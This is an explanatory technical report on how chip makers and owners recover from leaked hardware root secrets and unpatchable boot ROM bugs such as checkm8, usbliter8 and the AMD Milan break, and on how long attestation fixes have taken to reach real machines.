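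On 31 March 2026, Ermolov announced that he had extracted the wrapping key too. He used his own microcode to do it, according to Unmitigated Risk, a security blog that lists the break as unpatchable. All chips made from the same mask share the key, so they all lost this layer of protection at once. To impersonate a particular chip, an attacker still needs the encrypted values from its fuses. Anyone who copied those values in 2024 can now decrypt them, even if the owner has installed updates since.

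Before this happened, Lauverjat had expected Intel to revoke the affected processors if their attestation ever failed completely. Intel (2026) instead repeated that the work relied on old flaws and physical access, and said it would add a security advisory reference to its attestation service. In a forum follow-up, Intel described this as an informational change, which it had made for only one of the two affected processor versions. To reject these chips, a verifier probably has to exclude them itself. Few important services are likely to depend on them, because they are low-cost Pentium and Celeron processors.

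A leaked sealing key is harder to deal with than a leaked attestation key, because nobody can revoke a key that decrypts files. Intel says it erases its copy of the root sealing key after burning the key into the processor, which protects against theft from Intel but not from the chip. After a leak, the owner has to encrypt the data again with a key that doesn't come from that chip, but this doesn't protect copies the attacker already has.

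### Spare secrets

A chip with a second root secret in its fuses could switch to it if the first leaks, but the attack that exposed the first may also expose the second. AMD's Milan processors have two root secrets in their fuses, one for the older attestation system and one for the versioned keys. Buhren and colleagues extracted keys from both with the same attack.

It is safer to leave the spare fuses blank at the factory and burn random bits into them after the leak, as Caliptra allows. This keeps out an attacker who no longer has access to the chip, but one who still has access can extract the secret again if the flaw remains.

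Even a chip with no blank slot has some room for this in principle. A fuse can change from 0 to 1 but not back, and a random 256-bit secret has about 128 zeros. If the owner burned a random subset of those zeros, an attacker who knew the old secret would have about 2^128 possibilities to try. This would work only once, because about 64 zeros would be left, and a second repair would give only about 2^64 possibilities, which is too few.

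Milan's unprotected fuses would let the owner give the chip a new secret, but the owner would have to use the same flaws as the attacker to reach them. AMD's certificates would then no longer match the chip's key. AMD would have to learn the new secret, or at least the new public keys, and decide whether to believe that they came from a real Milan chip with an honest owner. Any spare secret, including one made with Caliptra's slots, has the same certification problem.

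### Enrolling a device again after inspection

Someone can instead inspect the device in person and vouch for a new key. Elod asked Intel about a procedure of this kind, which would combine a physical audit of the machine with keeping it under lock and key. It would go roughly as follows:

1. The inspector disconnects the machine from the network and looks for added or altered parts.
2. They write clean firmware to the flash chip with an external programmer and clear the machine's other memory.
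3. The machine generates a new key pair from fresh random numbers.
4. The inspector reads the public key over a direct cable and adds it to the verifiers' list of accepted devices.
5. The verifiers stop accepting the old identity, and the owner locks the machine away.

The random numbers must not come from the root secret, or the attacker could compute the new key. The machine also needs somewhere safe to keep the private key. If it saves the private key in flash, encrypted with a key that depends on the root secret, an attacker who later copies the flash can decrypt the private key. If it keeps the private key only in working memory, it loses the key at every restart and the inspector has to come back. Storing the private key in blank fuses, battery-backed memory or a separate security module would avoid both problems.

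Re-enrolment works well for a company that checks its own servers, because it trusts its own staff to inspect them. It is less useful to a cloud customer who chose confidential computing to avoid relying on the cloud provider, because the provider now vouches for the new key, whereas AMD or Intel certified the old one. An outside auditor could do the inspection, but customers would then depend on the auditor and the building's security for as long as they used the machine.

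The processor will also keep signing its built-in attestation reports with keys derived from the leaked secret. Customers' software has to check the new signature as well, and the new key has to be inaccessible to any code the attacker can run on the machine.

### Proving that a device has cleared its memory

In the second step of the inspection, a possibly infected machine has to clear its own memory. Malware could falsely report that it had done so and stay in memory. The inspector can't rely on a signed report either, because the machine no longer has a secret that would make its signature trustworthy.

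A proof of secure erasure solves this problem without a stored secret. The verifier sends the device enough random data to fill its memory, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it. A device that keeps room for malware can't store all the data, so the verifier eventually asks for a piece it lacks. Perito and Tsudik published the first protocol of this type in 2010, and Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) developed it further in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*.

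Suppose malware keeps 10% of the memory for itself. Each question then has a 10% chance of hitting a missing piece, so the malware passes all 71 questions with a probability of about 0.9^71, or 1 in 1,800. This calculation leaves out lucky guesses and cleverer ways to compress the data. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) gives a similar example that includes them. With 71 questions and 8 kilobytes of memory, the verifier has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being fooled into believing that the device has erased 90% of it.

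Sending enough data to fill 512 gigabytes of server memory would take about seven minutes over a 10-gigabit network link. Other protocols send only a short seed, from which the device computes a table that fills its memory. The designers choose the calculation so that a device can't recompute an entry it hasn't stored fast enough to answer on time. One early protocol of this type could guarantee the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory.

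None of these protocols uses a secret, so any computer that has the random data or the seed can produce the right answers. Malware can forward everything the verifier sends to an outside computer, which stores the data, and then relay that computer's answers. The verifier receives correct answers even though the device has erased nothing. Bursuc and colleagues note that this attack trivially defeats the protocols, which is why earlier designers required the device to be isolated, for example inside a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

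Bursuc and colleagues use timing instead of isolation. The verifier measures how long each answer takes and rejects slow ones. A signal can't travel faster than light, which covers 150 metres and back in a microsecond, so a verifier that allows one extra microsecond excludes any helper more than 150 metres from the device. They proved that their protocols are secure against a helper too far away to answer in time. The security proof for an earlier timed protocol had missed a flaw: the device could discard data that no later question could test.

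A helper inside the same machine is much harder to exclude by timing. A server's network card, disks and management controller have their own processors and memory, a few centimetres from the main processor. An infected part could store some of the data and still answer within the time limit. The inspector would probably have to remove these parts or erase them all at the same time.

Gil-Pons and colleagues tested seven protocols on three small microcontrollers with 138 to 440 kilobytes of memory. All three could run them, though the slower ones sometimes needed several seconds. No protocol was best in every setting. Server processors are far larger and have many layers of memory that ordinary software can't fill directly, so these results are of little use for judging them.

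The protocol also doesn't establish which device is answering, so Bursuc and colleagues assume that the verifier identifies it in some other way, such as by looking at it. Clearing the memory doesn't change the fuses either, so the device still has its leaked root secret afterwards. But erasure can remove an attacker's software before the machine generates a new key, which is all that re-enrolment requires of it.

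### A security module outside the processor

A motherboard can carry a separate security chip that checks the firmware in flash before the main processor starts, and this chip can have its own attestation key. If that key leaks, a technician can replace the security chip and keep the processor.

AMD pointed to this option in 2023, after the Berlin group used voltage disturbances to break the security processor in AMD's consumer chips. The company's *fTPM Voltage Fault Injection* says a mitigation may be possible on systems with such a chip, and recommends that computer makers look into it. It doesn't explain how the module would stop someone who can already reach the processor's power supply.

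The module has a clearer benefit against the 2026 attack on Milan, which requires the attacker to rewrite the flash. A module that blocks unauthorised changes would stop a remote attacker before they reached the root secret. AMD gives similar advice for some of its Threadripper PRO workstation processors, which Shen and Qin say have Milan's flawed boot ROM but no versioned keys.

After a leak, the module can give the machine a new identity, but it can attest only to what it can observe, such as the firmware image in flash. It generally can't verify that the processor is running that image or that a customer's memory is protected, because it would have to rely on the processor's responses, which an attacker with the root secret can forge.

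A module that is easy to replace is also easy to move, so a hostile owner could attach it to a clean machine and present its reports as coming from a different one. Soldering the module to the board, or linking it to the processor with a key that both receive during inspection, would make this harder. But the keyed link is only as secure as the processor's storage for the key, which brings back the storage problem from re-enrolment.

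### Replacing the chip

Replacing the processor is the only remedy that provides both a root secret the attacker has never seen and a manufacturer's certificate that customers already accept.

Replacing a Milan processor with another Milan makes sense only if the owner can keep attackers away from the flash and the hardware, because the new chip has the same boot ROM and the same unprotected fuses. The newer Genoa and Turin processors don't have the boot ROM flaw, but they need a different socket and type of memory. Most Milan owners who replace the chip therefore need to replace the whole server.

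The old secret remains usable even if the owner destroys the old chip. Whoever copied the secret can keep signing reports in the chip's name until verifiers reject the chip's ID. An owner who scraps a compromised processor should therefore also report it. Many would probably forget, and forgetting would cause no obvious harm.

### A chip whose key someone copied before the sale

Elod's question was about second-hand processors, whose previous owners had time alone with the hardware. The remedy depends on what the previous owner kept.

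| What the previous owner kept | Effect of a security update | What else the buyer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Malware on the machine | May remove it, if the malware doesn't interfere | Rewrite the flash externally and clear the memory |
| The signing key for one patch level | Makes the key useless once verifiers demand a higher level | Ask for revocation until then |
| The root secret | None | Enrol a new key after inspection, or replace the chip |

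The buyer usually can't tell which row applies. An exception is one of the 2026 methods, which tries each of the secret's 256 fuses in turn and leaves all of them burned. The chip can then no longer produce signatures that match AMD's certificates, so a buyer who requests a report would notice. The thief has the only working copy of the original secret. The 2021 voltage attack reads the secret without changing the fuses, so the chip's signatures would still match.

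Erasing the memory before a sale is still worthwhile. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) points out that it helps keep the seller's data confidential and gives the buyer evidence that the device has no malware. Sellers with valuable data need something stronger, because Gil-Pons and colleagues note that these erasure protocols aren't designed to resist forensic recovery. No kind of erasure on the chip affects a key that the seller has stored on another computer.

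A buyer who uses the machine privately may not need to do much about a copied attestation key. They know where the machine is and can connect to it directly, so they don't have to rely on a remote attestation report. They should still avoid using the chip's built-in keys to encrypt anything important.

A buyer who rents the machine to others has a more serious problem, because customers can't distinguish its reports from the previous owner's forgeries. A cloud provider can't solve this by loading AMD's shared provider key (the VLEK) onto the chip, because a previous owner who had the root secret and could record the delivery might recover that key too. If the previous owner is caught forging reports, the manufacturer may revoke the chip's certificate, and verifiers will then reject the buyer's machine as well. For this use, a new chip with a reliable record of who has handled it is probably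 worth the extra cost.

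## Boot ROM bugs in chips already sold

A bug in the boot ROM affects every chip with the same ROM, which can mean millions of devices, and the manufacturer normally can't fix it after the chips are sold. By comparison, extracting a root secret usually lets an attacker impersonate one chip.

Manufacturers make the boot ROM permanent so that attackers can't rewrite it. This also helps after a successful attack, because someone who exploits a bug in the ROM can't save anything there. When the device restarts, it runs the original code, which still has the bug, and the attacker has to repeat the attack. Researchers call this a tethered attack.

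### Five bugs compared

| Bug | Chips affected | Access needed | Does control survive a restart? | What stayed protected | What the maker did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tegra X1 flaw (2018) | Nvidia's Tegra X1, used in the Nintendo Switch | USB, in recovery mode | No | Little inside the console | Corrected newly made units with fuses |
| checkm8 (2019) | Apple A5 to A11 | USB, in recovery mode | No | Most user data, if the attacker lacks the passcode | Limited the damage through iOS 14 and iOS 16, and corrected the ROM from A12 |
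| CVE-2019-0090 | Most Intel chipsets from about 2015 to 2019 | Physical access, according to Intel | Not by itself, but a stolen key stays stolen | Depends on whether the attacker gets the chipset's key | Blocked the known route with firmware, and corrected later chips |
| CVE-2026-25262 | Four Qualcomm modem families and three phone chips | USB, in download mode | Apparently not by itself | Little, because an attacker can take over the modem's processor too | No known repair for existing chips |
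| usbliter8 (2026) | Apple A12, A13, S4 and S5 | USB, in recovery mode, with a small circuit board | No | The separate security processor and user data | No announced fix for these chips, but A14, S6 and later ones were already safe |

All of these bugs except Intel's involve a boot ROM mode that accepts data over USB so that a technician can revive a device whose stored firmware is damaged. Apple calls its version Device Firmware Update (DFU) mode. The ROM has to handle messages from an unknown computer before any other software has loaded, and USB is complicated. MITRE describes the Tegra bug as a buffer overflow, meaning that the ROM could write more data into a piece of memory than that memory could hold.

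An attacker needs physical access to the device to exploit any of the four USB bugs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* therefore says the main risk is to seized, stolen or unattended devices.

Intel's bug is in the ROM of its management engine. During start-up, the engine turned on its memory protection slightly too late, so other parts of the chip could write to its memory first. Intel released firmware in 2019 that blocked the known way of doing this. In 2020, Positive Technologies reported that the cause lay in the ROM and that there might be other ways to exploit it. It also warned that an attacker might extract a key shared by a whole generation of chipsets.

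### Correcting new units at the factory

Nintendo had sold nearly 18 million Switch consoles by the end of March 2018, a few weeks before researchers published the Tegra flaw. Nvidia could not change the ROM in those consoles, but the chip's design allowed small ROM errors to be corrected during production.

Some of the Tegra's fuses hold short patches. When the processor reaches a listed address in the ROM, the hardware substitutes a corrected instruction, much as a processor's redirect points do for microcode. The factory can burn patches into these fuses before it locks them and ships the device. From about the middle of 2018, new consoles had the same faulty ROM but with a patch in the fuses, and the published attack no longer worked on them. Older consoles had these fuses too, but the factory had already locked them.

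MITRE's *CWE-1310*, an entry on unpatchable ROM code, recommends fuse patches because they let the manufacturer correct its next batch of chips without changing the full ROM, which would require a new mask and new wafers. Fuses can also correct finished chips that are still in a warehouse.

Trail of Bits pointed out in *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019) that Apple was still selling the iPhone 8 and some iPads with the checkm8 bug, even though the iPhone XS, XR and 11 already had a corrected ROM. If Apple had a way to correct finished A11 chips at the factory, it doesn't seem to have used it.

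Factory repair doesn't stop people who want the bug from finding it. Those who wanted to run their own software on a Switch compared serial numbers to find older consoles without the repair.

### What checkm8 couldn't reach

Since the iPhone 5s, Apple's phones have had a Secure Enclave, a separate processor that guards the user's data. Trail of Bits notes that Apple's threat model for the enclave included another boot ROM exploit.

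Apple's *The Secure Enclave* describes how the enclave is separated from the main processor, with its own boot ROM and encryption for its own memory. The main processor loads the enclave's operating system at start-up, but the enclave's ROM checks the signature. If the signature is wrong, the enclave stops working until the next reset. Someone who has taken over the main processor can therefore disable the enclave but can't choose its software.

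The enclave's encryption hardware can use the device's root secret, but no software can read it, even inside the enclave. An attacker who controls the main processor for an hour therefore can't copy the secret and continue the attack on another computer. Shen and Qin could do this after breaking AMD's Milan boot ROM.

The phone derives the keys for most of the user's files from both this secret and the passcode. checkm8 doesn't affect the enclave and can't break the passcode, according to *Forensically Sound checkm8 Based Extraction of iPhone 5s, 6, 6s and SE* by Elcomsoft, which sells data extraction tools to investigators. Without the passcode, investigators can read only the limited data available before a phone's first unlock.

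Trail of Bits describes a further precaution against an attacker who controls the boot ROM and wants to demote the phone, which means switching it into a mode Apple's engineers use for debugging. Demotion forces the enclave to change the key it combines with the passcode, which makes the existing data permanently unreadable.

These protections don't help if the attacker knows the passcode, as investigators often do. With checkm8 and the passcode, they could copy a phone's whole file system. The exploit changes only working memory, so the copy is also good evidence.

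Apple then used software updates to limit what attackers could do with checkm8. According to the checkra1n project, which used checkm8 to build a tool for removing Apple's software restrictions, iOS 14 makes the enclave crash the phone if it receives a request to decrypt user data after the phone has started from DFU mode. An attacker using checkm8 has to start the phone from DFU mode, and checkm8 gives no control over the enclave. The change covered most devices with an A10 or later chip, but not Apple TVs or the security chips in Macs.

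Investigators could still get in by first removing the passcode in the phone's settings, although this altered the data they were trying to preserve. On A10 chips this soon became unnecessary, because researchers found a flaw in the enclave itself that let them turn off the new check. Nobody found such a flaw in the A11, according to Elcomsoft's *iOS 16*. In iOS 16, Apple blocked the passcode workaround on the A11. If the owner has set a passcode at any time since first setting up the phone, checkm8 can't be used to extract the data, even after the passcode is removed.

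The outcome depended on the chip and on the software Apple still offered for it. The A5 and A6 had no Secure Enclave. The A7 to A9 had one but did not get the iOS 14 check. The A10 got the check but later lost it, and the A11 is the only affected chip that has kept it.

Checkm8 was also only one way to extract the data. For A11 phones on iOS 14 and 15, Elcomsoft's *The Implications of Resetting the Screen Lock Passcode in iOS Forensics* recommends a different low-level method that works whether or not the phone has a passcode set.

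### When the enclave's own ROM has a bug

A second processor brings a second boot ROM, which can also have bugs, as happened with the A10. Apple's newer chips have hardware to deal with such bugs.

From the A10 onwards, Apple's chips can derive keys from the root secret and a hash of the enclave's operating system. These work much like DICE keys, so an altered operating system can't decrypt data that belongs to the genuine one. At first the enclave's boot ROM supplied the hash, so an attacker who took over that ROM might have supplied the genuine software's hash while running different software.

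The A13 introduced a Boot Monitor, which measures the software in the ROM's place:

1. At start-up, the hardware lets the enclave's processor run only the boot ROM.
2. The ROM loads the operating system and tells the Boot Monitor where it is in memory.
3. The Boot Monitor resets the processor, hashes the loaded code, gives permission to run it and starts it.
4. It repeats this whenever the enclave adds new code, and keeps a running hash of everything so far.
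5. At the end of start-up, it sends the final hash directly to the hardware that derives the keys.

A faulty ROM might still start the wrong operating system, but it could not misreport which one it had started. Apple aims to keep the keys tied to the right software even if the enclave's boot ROM has a vulnerability. This still depends on the Boot Monitor having no serious bugs. That isn't certain, but it is a safer assumption than for a boot ROM because the Boot Monitor does much less.

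### usbliter8 and Apple's response

On 18 June 2026 the security company Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, an exploit for the boot ROMs of Apple's A12, A13, S4 and S5 chips. Affected products include phones from the iPhone XS to the iPhone 11 and several iPads and watches. 9to5Mac's *New unpatchable exploit targets Apple devices with A12 and A13 chips* also lists the HomePod mini speaker and the Studio Display monitor. VPNCentral's *Unpatchable usbliter8 Exploit Breaks Apple A12 and A13 SecureROM Boot Chain* says the published release describes the exploit as tethered.

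Paradigm Shift's *Introducing usbliter8* (2026) traces the exploit to two mistakes. The USB controller, designed by Synopsys, can write incoming data to the wrong part of memory. Apple's chips have a unit that can restrict where such a component writes, but the A12 and A13 ROMs leave it set to allow everything. From the A14 onwards, the ROM appears to set up this unit correctly, and the exploit fails. The exploit also fails on the A11, because its USB code corrects the controller's position after every message.

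A person who replaced an iPhone X with an iPhone 11 in September 2019 to escape checkm8 exchanged one unpatchable boot ROM bug for another, which became public six years and nine months later. Paradigm Shift again recommends newer hardware as the most effective protection. That is still the best advice available, but a new ROM removes only the bugs that its designers knew about or happened to avoid.

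Somebody may also have been using the bug before it became public. Magnet Forensics, which sells tools for extracting data from phones, sued Paradigm Shift in July 2026. According to 9to5Mac's *New lawsuit alleges unpatchable Apple chip exploit was developed using stolen trade secrets* (2026), Magnet says a former engineer worked on essentially the same capability for the company between November 2023 and November 2024. If this is right, at least one company was working on the exploit a year and a half or more before Apple's customers heard of it.

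A judge then ordered the exploit taken offline, Chawake (2026) reported on 27 July in *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline*. By then the code had been public for weeks, and more than 280 people had bookmarked it within hours of its release. The order may slow down newcomers, but it can't remove copies already made.

Apple told SecurityWeek (*New Exploit Bypasses Apple's Boot Defenses, Affects Millions of iPhones*) that the usbliter8 exploit does not bypass its data protection, that Macs and devices with an A14, S6 or newer chip are unaffected, and that it had fixed the vulnerability in newer devices years earlier. This statement doesn't make clear whether Apple had found the bug itself or had set up the A14 correctly for other reasons. Paganini (2026), in *usbliter8 Brings Unpatchable BootROM Exploit to Apple A12 and A13 Devices*, found no Apple advisory and no entry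 in the public register of vulnerabilities as of 19 June. Apple doesn't appear to have announced a mitigation since then.

Protecting user data after a boot ROM exploit may take less additional work on Apple's newer chips than it did in 2019. According to Apple's description of the boot process, the boot ROM on the A12 and later chips records in a register that the device is about to enter DFU mode, and the enclave uses that register to limit access to user data. An attacker has to enter DFU mode before running the exploit, so the boot ROM sets the register before the attack. This helps only if the attacker can't clear the register afterwards.

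Paradigm Shift warns that control of the main boot ROM makes it easier to look for flaws in the enclave, but has not demonstrated one. Such a flaw would probably do more harm on the A12, which has no Boot Monitor, than on the A13.

Apple is also phasing out support for the A12. *These iPhones support iOS 27* (Vikhyat, 2026) reports that Apple scheduled iOS 27 for release on 14 September. The update still runs on the iPhone 11, which uses the A13, according to AppleInsider (2026). Apple could therefore add restrictions for A13 phones in a major update, as it did for the A11 in iOS 16. The A12 iPhones are not on the list of supported devices, and The Executive Brief's *iOS 27 keeps iPhone support intact, but iPadOS 27 drops A12-era models* reports that three A12 iPads have lost support too. Apple may still send these devices smaller security updates.

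### A second processor that didn't help

Qualcomm's chips also have more than one processor, but this did not contain CVE-2026-25262. Kozlov and Anufrienko of the security company Kaspersky studied a modem chip, the MDM9207, in which an ordinary ARM processor sits beside a second processor that handles the mobile connection. Kozlov and Anufrienko, in *Qualcomm BootROM*, list the assumptions they started with:

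- The ARM boot ROM runs only verified code.
- A protected mode on the ARM processor restricts access to the modem processor's memory.
- Nobody can read the modem processor's boot ROM.
- The modem processor's boot ROM also runs only verified code.

A bug in the first boot ROM let them defeat all four. The modem processor checks signatures, but the ARM processor has access to a setting that makes the modem processor skip the check. They also turned on the debugging connections to both processors and found a way to make the chip misread its fuses. Burned fuses can't be reset, but this gives no protection if the rest of the chip receives the wrong values.

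Apple's enclave and Qualcomm's modem processor each have a separate boot ROM with its own signature check. Unlike Qualcomm's main processor, Apple's can't make the second processor skip that check. A second processor limits the damage from a break in the first only if the first has no control over it. Chip designers often give the main processor that control because it has to manage power, clocks and memory for the rest of the chip.

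Kozlov and Anufrienko advise owners to replace the chips physically. This is much harder than buying a new phone, because manufacturers solder these modems into products such as utility meters and networking equipment, and the owners may not know which modem is inside. Many will probably keep the chip until they scrap the product.

### "Cannot be patched" and "cannot be contained"

A manufacturer has patched a bug when the attack no longer works. It has contained the bug when the attack still works but no longer gives the attacker something specific, so anyone who claims a bug is contained has to say what the attacker can no longer get.

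The boot ROM in an iPhone X, which has an A11 chip, is the same as it was in 2017, and the checkm8 exploit still gives an attacker full control of the main processor on iOS 16. But the attacker can't use that control to decrypt the owner's files. Press reports often said that no software patch could fix checkm8. Elcomsoft wrote in 2022 that this had turned out to be wrong, because Apple had mostly fixed the bug on the A11 with iOS 16. That is a fair description for a company that sells data extraction.

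An owner who wants to run unapproved software doesn't have to break the phone's encryption, because they know the passcode and can erase the phone first. They also don't mind reconnecting a cable after each restart. No version of iOS can stop the exploit, because it runs before iOS starts. iOS 16 can withhold the old data from this owner, but it can't restore Apple's control over what the processor runs.

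User data stayed protected because its keys were behind hardware that the broken ROM didn't control and depended on a passcode that a thief doesn't know. Secure boot has no such second barrier. Its purpose is to control what the main processor runs, so an attacker who can choose that code has already defeated it.

A remote service can sometimes do better, because it can refuse a device that fails a check. When a device contacts certain Apple services, Apple verifies the enclave's version using keys tied to the enclave's operating system. However, a phone controlled through usbliter8 still has a genuine enclave running genuine software, so this check would probably not detect altered software on the main processor.

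### Building a boot ROM that can be repaired

The simplest precaution is to put less in the ROM. The ROM has to find the next boot stage, check its signature and version, and pass on a secret. It doesn't strictly need USB, and most of the bugs in the table could not have occurred without it.

Manufacturers include USB in the boot ROM because the factory often loads a device's first software through it. USB also provides a recovery mode, without which a phone with corrupted flash is useless until somebody opens it and attaches a programmer. A designer who removes USB from the ROM has to provide another way to recover the device, such as a spare copy of the next boot stage.

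The usual compromise is for the ROM to check a small, updatable second-stage loader in flash, which handles USB, storage and everything else that is complicated. Bugs in the loader can then be fixed with an ordinary firmware update. OpenTitan, an open-source design for security chips, has a replaceable extension of this kind.

The code left in the ROM still has to be right the first time. Some of it is suitable for mathematical proof. Apple says it has proved the encryption in its public-key hardware correct since the A13, but the A13 was still vulnerable to usbliter8 because the mistakes were in the USB handling. A proof covers only what someone chose to prove, which is another reason to have few parts.

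Designers can also reserve space for patches to the ROM itself. *CWE-1310* describes one version in which the ROM loads a signed patch from ordinary storage at the next start, and another in which the manufacturer burns the patch into fuses at the factory or in the field. MITRE rates both as only moderately effective, because some hardware set-up and signature checking must always run before any patch can.

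Suppose a ROM with signed patches starts up in this order:

1. Turn on the clocks and memory.
2. Read the patch from flash.
3. Check the patch's signature and version.
4. Apply the patch.
5. Load the firmware, or offer USB recovery if there isn't any.

A patch can correct only step 5. This is still useful, since it would have fixed the USB bugs, but a mistake in step 3 would affect the repair mechanism itself. EntrySign was such a mistake, and AMD could repair it only because the faulty loader still accepted genuine patches.

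The patch in step 2 is in flash, so an attacker could delete it and bring the bug back. To prevent this, the update has to burn a fuse that stops the ROM from ever starting without a patch. If the flash later becomes corrupted, the ROM can't safely offer USB recovery either, because that would expose the unpatched recovery code the attacker wants to reach.

Patches stored in fuses avoid this problem because nobody can delete them, but they have to be tiny. A kilobyte of replacement code would take 8,192 fuses, 32 times as many as a 256-bit root secret. This is enough to correct a few instructions or turn off a feature, but not to rewrite a USB driver.

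Either mechanism also has to work when it is needed. *CWE-1310* gives an example from a 2021 hardware security contest. The chip design had an ordinary boot ROM, a patchable one, and a switch to choose between them, but the code for the switch named the ordinary ROM in both positions, so the chip could never use the patchable one. The fix was to change one name, which is possible only before manufacture. A designer could easily miss this mistake because the chip works normally until someone tries to patch it.

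### The case against a patchable root

The main objection to a patchable root is that it gives attackers another target. With a fixed ROM, an attacker who finds a bug has to repeat the attack after every restart. If the ROM accepts patches, an attacker who gets past the signature check or steals the signing key could install a change that runs at every start, before any other defence. Installing clean firmware would not remove the change, and if it were written to fuses, it would be permanent.

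If a chip's patch fuses stay writable, owners can receive repairs in the field, but attackers who reach the fuses can write to them too. Shen and Qin used the writable fuses in AMD's Milan to make the chip accept their own firmware. The Tegra's patch fuses are locked at the factory, which prevents this but also meant nobody could repair the consoles already sold.

This objection is strong if patches can do anything, but it is weaker than it seems if the concern is a leaked signing key. In most designs, anyone with the manufacturer's firmware key can already run any firmware on the chip. The main added danger of a malicious ROM patch is that it runs earlier, when the root secret may still be readable.

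A designer can remove much of that advantage. As in DICE, the hardware could mix a hash of the patch into the secret it passes on, so that a malicious patch would give the chip different keys from those it gets with the genuine patch. The designer could also allow only patches that turn something off. A fuse that permanently disables USB recovery would have stopped the published attacks on the Tegra and on Apple's chips, and an attacker who burned it could only make the device harder to revive.

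Given these limits, a patchable ROM seems better than a fixed one for owners who want repairs. The five bugs in the table came from large companies with strong reasons to get their boot code right, so designers should expect more such bugs.

Being able to patch a boot ROM makes much less difference when the owner wants to keep the bug and can decline the update. Even if Nvidia had left the Switch's patch fuses writable, people who had searched by serial number for an old, vulnerable console would not have installed the patch. Nintendo's remaining power over them was to ban modified consoles from its online service.

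## How long recovery has taken in practice

Recovery depends on several parties acting in turn. The processor maker writes a patch, the computer maker packages it, the owner installs it, and verifiers begin to reject machines without it. An attacker can keep using the flaw until that last step. The best public measurements come from Intel's SGX, where the wait has ranged from a few weeks to a year.

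### Waiting for the computer maker

van Schaik and colleagues measured how long computer makers took to package Intel's patches. They downloaded every BIOS update they could find from ASRock, Dell, Gigabyte, HP, Lenovo and MSI. The release notes were inconsistent, so the researchers searched the files themselves for microcode and found about 173,000 microcode updates. About 5,300 of these were the first to fix, on a particular product, one of six SGX flaws that broke attestation. Intel had disclosed the six flaws between 2018 and 2020.

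For each manufacturer, the researchers worked out how many days after disclosure half of its products had a fix. The median manufacturer took 52 days. HP was the fastest at 25 days and Lenovo the slowest at 125. Some products had a fix before the public knew about the flaw, while others did not get one for many months.

These figures probably understate the delay, because they leave out products that never got a fix. If a manufacturer fixes only 60 of its 100 affected models, the first 30 within 52 days, its median time to a fix is 52 days, even though 70 models are still vulnerable at that point.

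The figures also measure when an update became available, not when owners installed it. Owners usually have to install BIOS updates by hand, and the standard advice is to do so only when necessary, because a failed update can damage the motherboard. The researchers couldn't check remotely which BIOS a machine was running, but they suspect that many owners never updated.

Some measured delays may instead be too long, because manufacturers sometimes delete old updates from their websites, and the earliest surviving update with a fix may be later than the first one released.

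Computer makers were slower with microcode in general, much of which isn't urgent. The median delay, counted from a patch's first appearance in any manufacturer's BIOS, was 61 days for Intel microcode and 98 days for AMD's. Lenovo's median for AMD was 1,043 days, though the researchers suspect their method exaggerated it. AMD's fix for EntrySign also needed a new BIOS, so it too had to wait for computer makers to release one.

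Microsoft was often faster, releasing Windows updates for two of the six SGX flaws on the day of disclosure and for a third within a week, although the others took 50 or 83 days. These updates loaded the new microcode but couldn't restore the machine's attestation status. With EPID, Intel's older attestation system, the processor derived its keys before Windows started, so the machine kept reporting its old patch level until the owner installed a new BIOS.

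Intel's newer servers can raise their version number while running, so the 52-day figure doesn't apply to every fix today. It is still a useful guide for fixes that need a new BIOS.

### The Secret Network's shared seed

The Secret Network is a blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers (nodes) maintain. Most blockchains are public, but this one encrypts users' transactions and decrypts them only inside SGX enclaves. Every node has to process the same transactions, so every enclave held the same 32-byte seed and derived the decryption keys from it. The seed had not changed since the network began running private programs in September 2020.

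To join, a new node sent an attestation report. If Intel's service confirmed that the machine was trustworthy, the existing nodes encrypted the seed for the new node and sent it. A node needed a deposit of about $35,000 to propose new blocks, but not to follow the ledger.

On 9 August 2022, researchers disclosed ÆPIC Leak, a flaw that lets a machine's administrator read data from enclaves. The attack's source code was public. Many in the Secret Network community believed the flaw didn't affect them, because the original research had not attacked any processor that supported the server firmware required by the network's documentation. Van Schaik and colleagues bought an HPE server with a vulnerable processor that supported this firmware. Intel's service still rated the server as fully trusted, so the network gave it the seed, which the researchers extracted.

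With the seed, they could have read every private transaction since the network began, along with users' balances and transfer histories. They tested this only on their own transactions. The seed didn't let them steal funds or alter the ledger directly, because the network's designers had not relied on SGX to prevent that.

According to their website, SGX.Fail (*How Stuff Gets eXposed*), the researchers warned the network's developers on 1 October, 53 days after ÆPIC Leak became public. The developers stopped all new registrations on 4 October by withdrawing their access key to Intel's attestation service. On 2 November they admitted processor types without the flaw, and after Intel's recovery on 29 November they could also admit patched machines of the affected types.

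The developers reacted within three days of the warning, but the risk remained because an attacker who had joined the network before 4 October had a sealed copy of the seed on their own machine and could extract it months later without contacting the network. Joining required no special skill, and some honest operators had probably put the seed on vulnerable machines without realising it. The developers estimated that 4% of the nodes registered before the freeze were potentially vulnerable. That estimate excludes anyone who used a legitimate node to pass the seed to a vulnerable machine without registering it.

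The network later moved to a new seed, and node operators deleted the old one. This protected new transactions, but van Schaik and colleagues concluded that users should assume the old transactions were no longer private, since nobody could show that every copy of the old seed was gone.

### PowerDVD's out-of-date customers

In the Secret Network's case, Intel had not yet started rejecting vulnerable machines. CyberLink, the maker of PowerDVD, knew from Intel's attestation results which machines were out of date and accepted them anyway.

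CyberLink's PowerDVD was the only program licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on PCs. It kept the disc keys in an SGX enclave to stop users from copying films. Van Schaik and colleagues used Foreshadow, a 2018 attack, to extract attestation keys from a PC with an unpatched Intel Skylake processor. CyberLink's server accepted their false attestation reports and sent them the disc keys, and they played an unmodified disc on a Linux computer without SGX.

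Intel had released a fix for Foreshadow in 2018, but this didn't help CyberLink. Someone who wants to copy films can leave one PC unpatched and use it to get the disc keys for as long as the server accepts that PC, even if every other customer has updated.

CyberLink had a commercial reason to be lenient. PowerDVD already needed a PC with SGX, and many of its users would have struggled with a BIOS update. Intel then dropped SGX from its 11th- and 12th-generation processors for PCs, so the remaining customers had increasingly old machines. By 2023, Skylake was out of support and got no fix for Downfall, a newly disclosed SGX flaw. If CyberLink had insisted on fully patched machines, some customers could not have complied.

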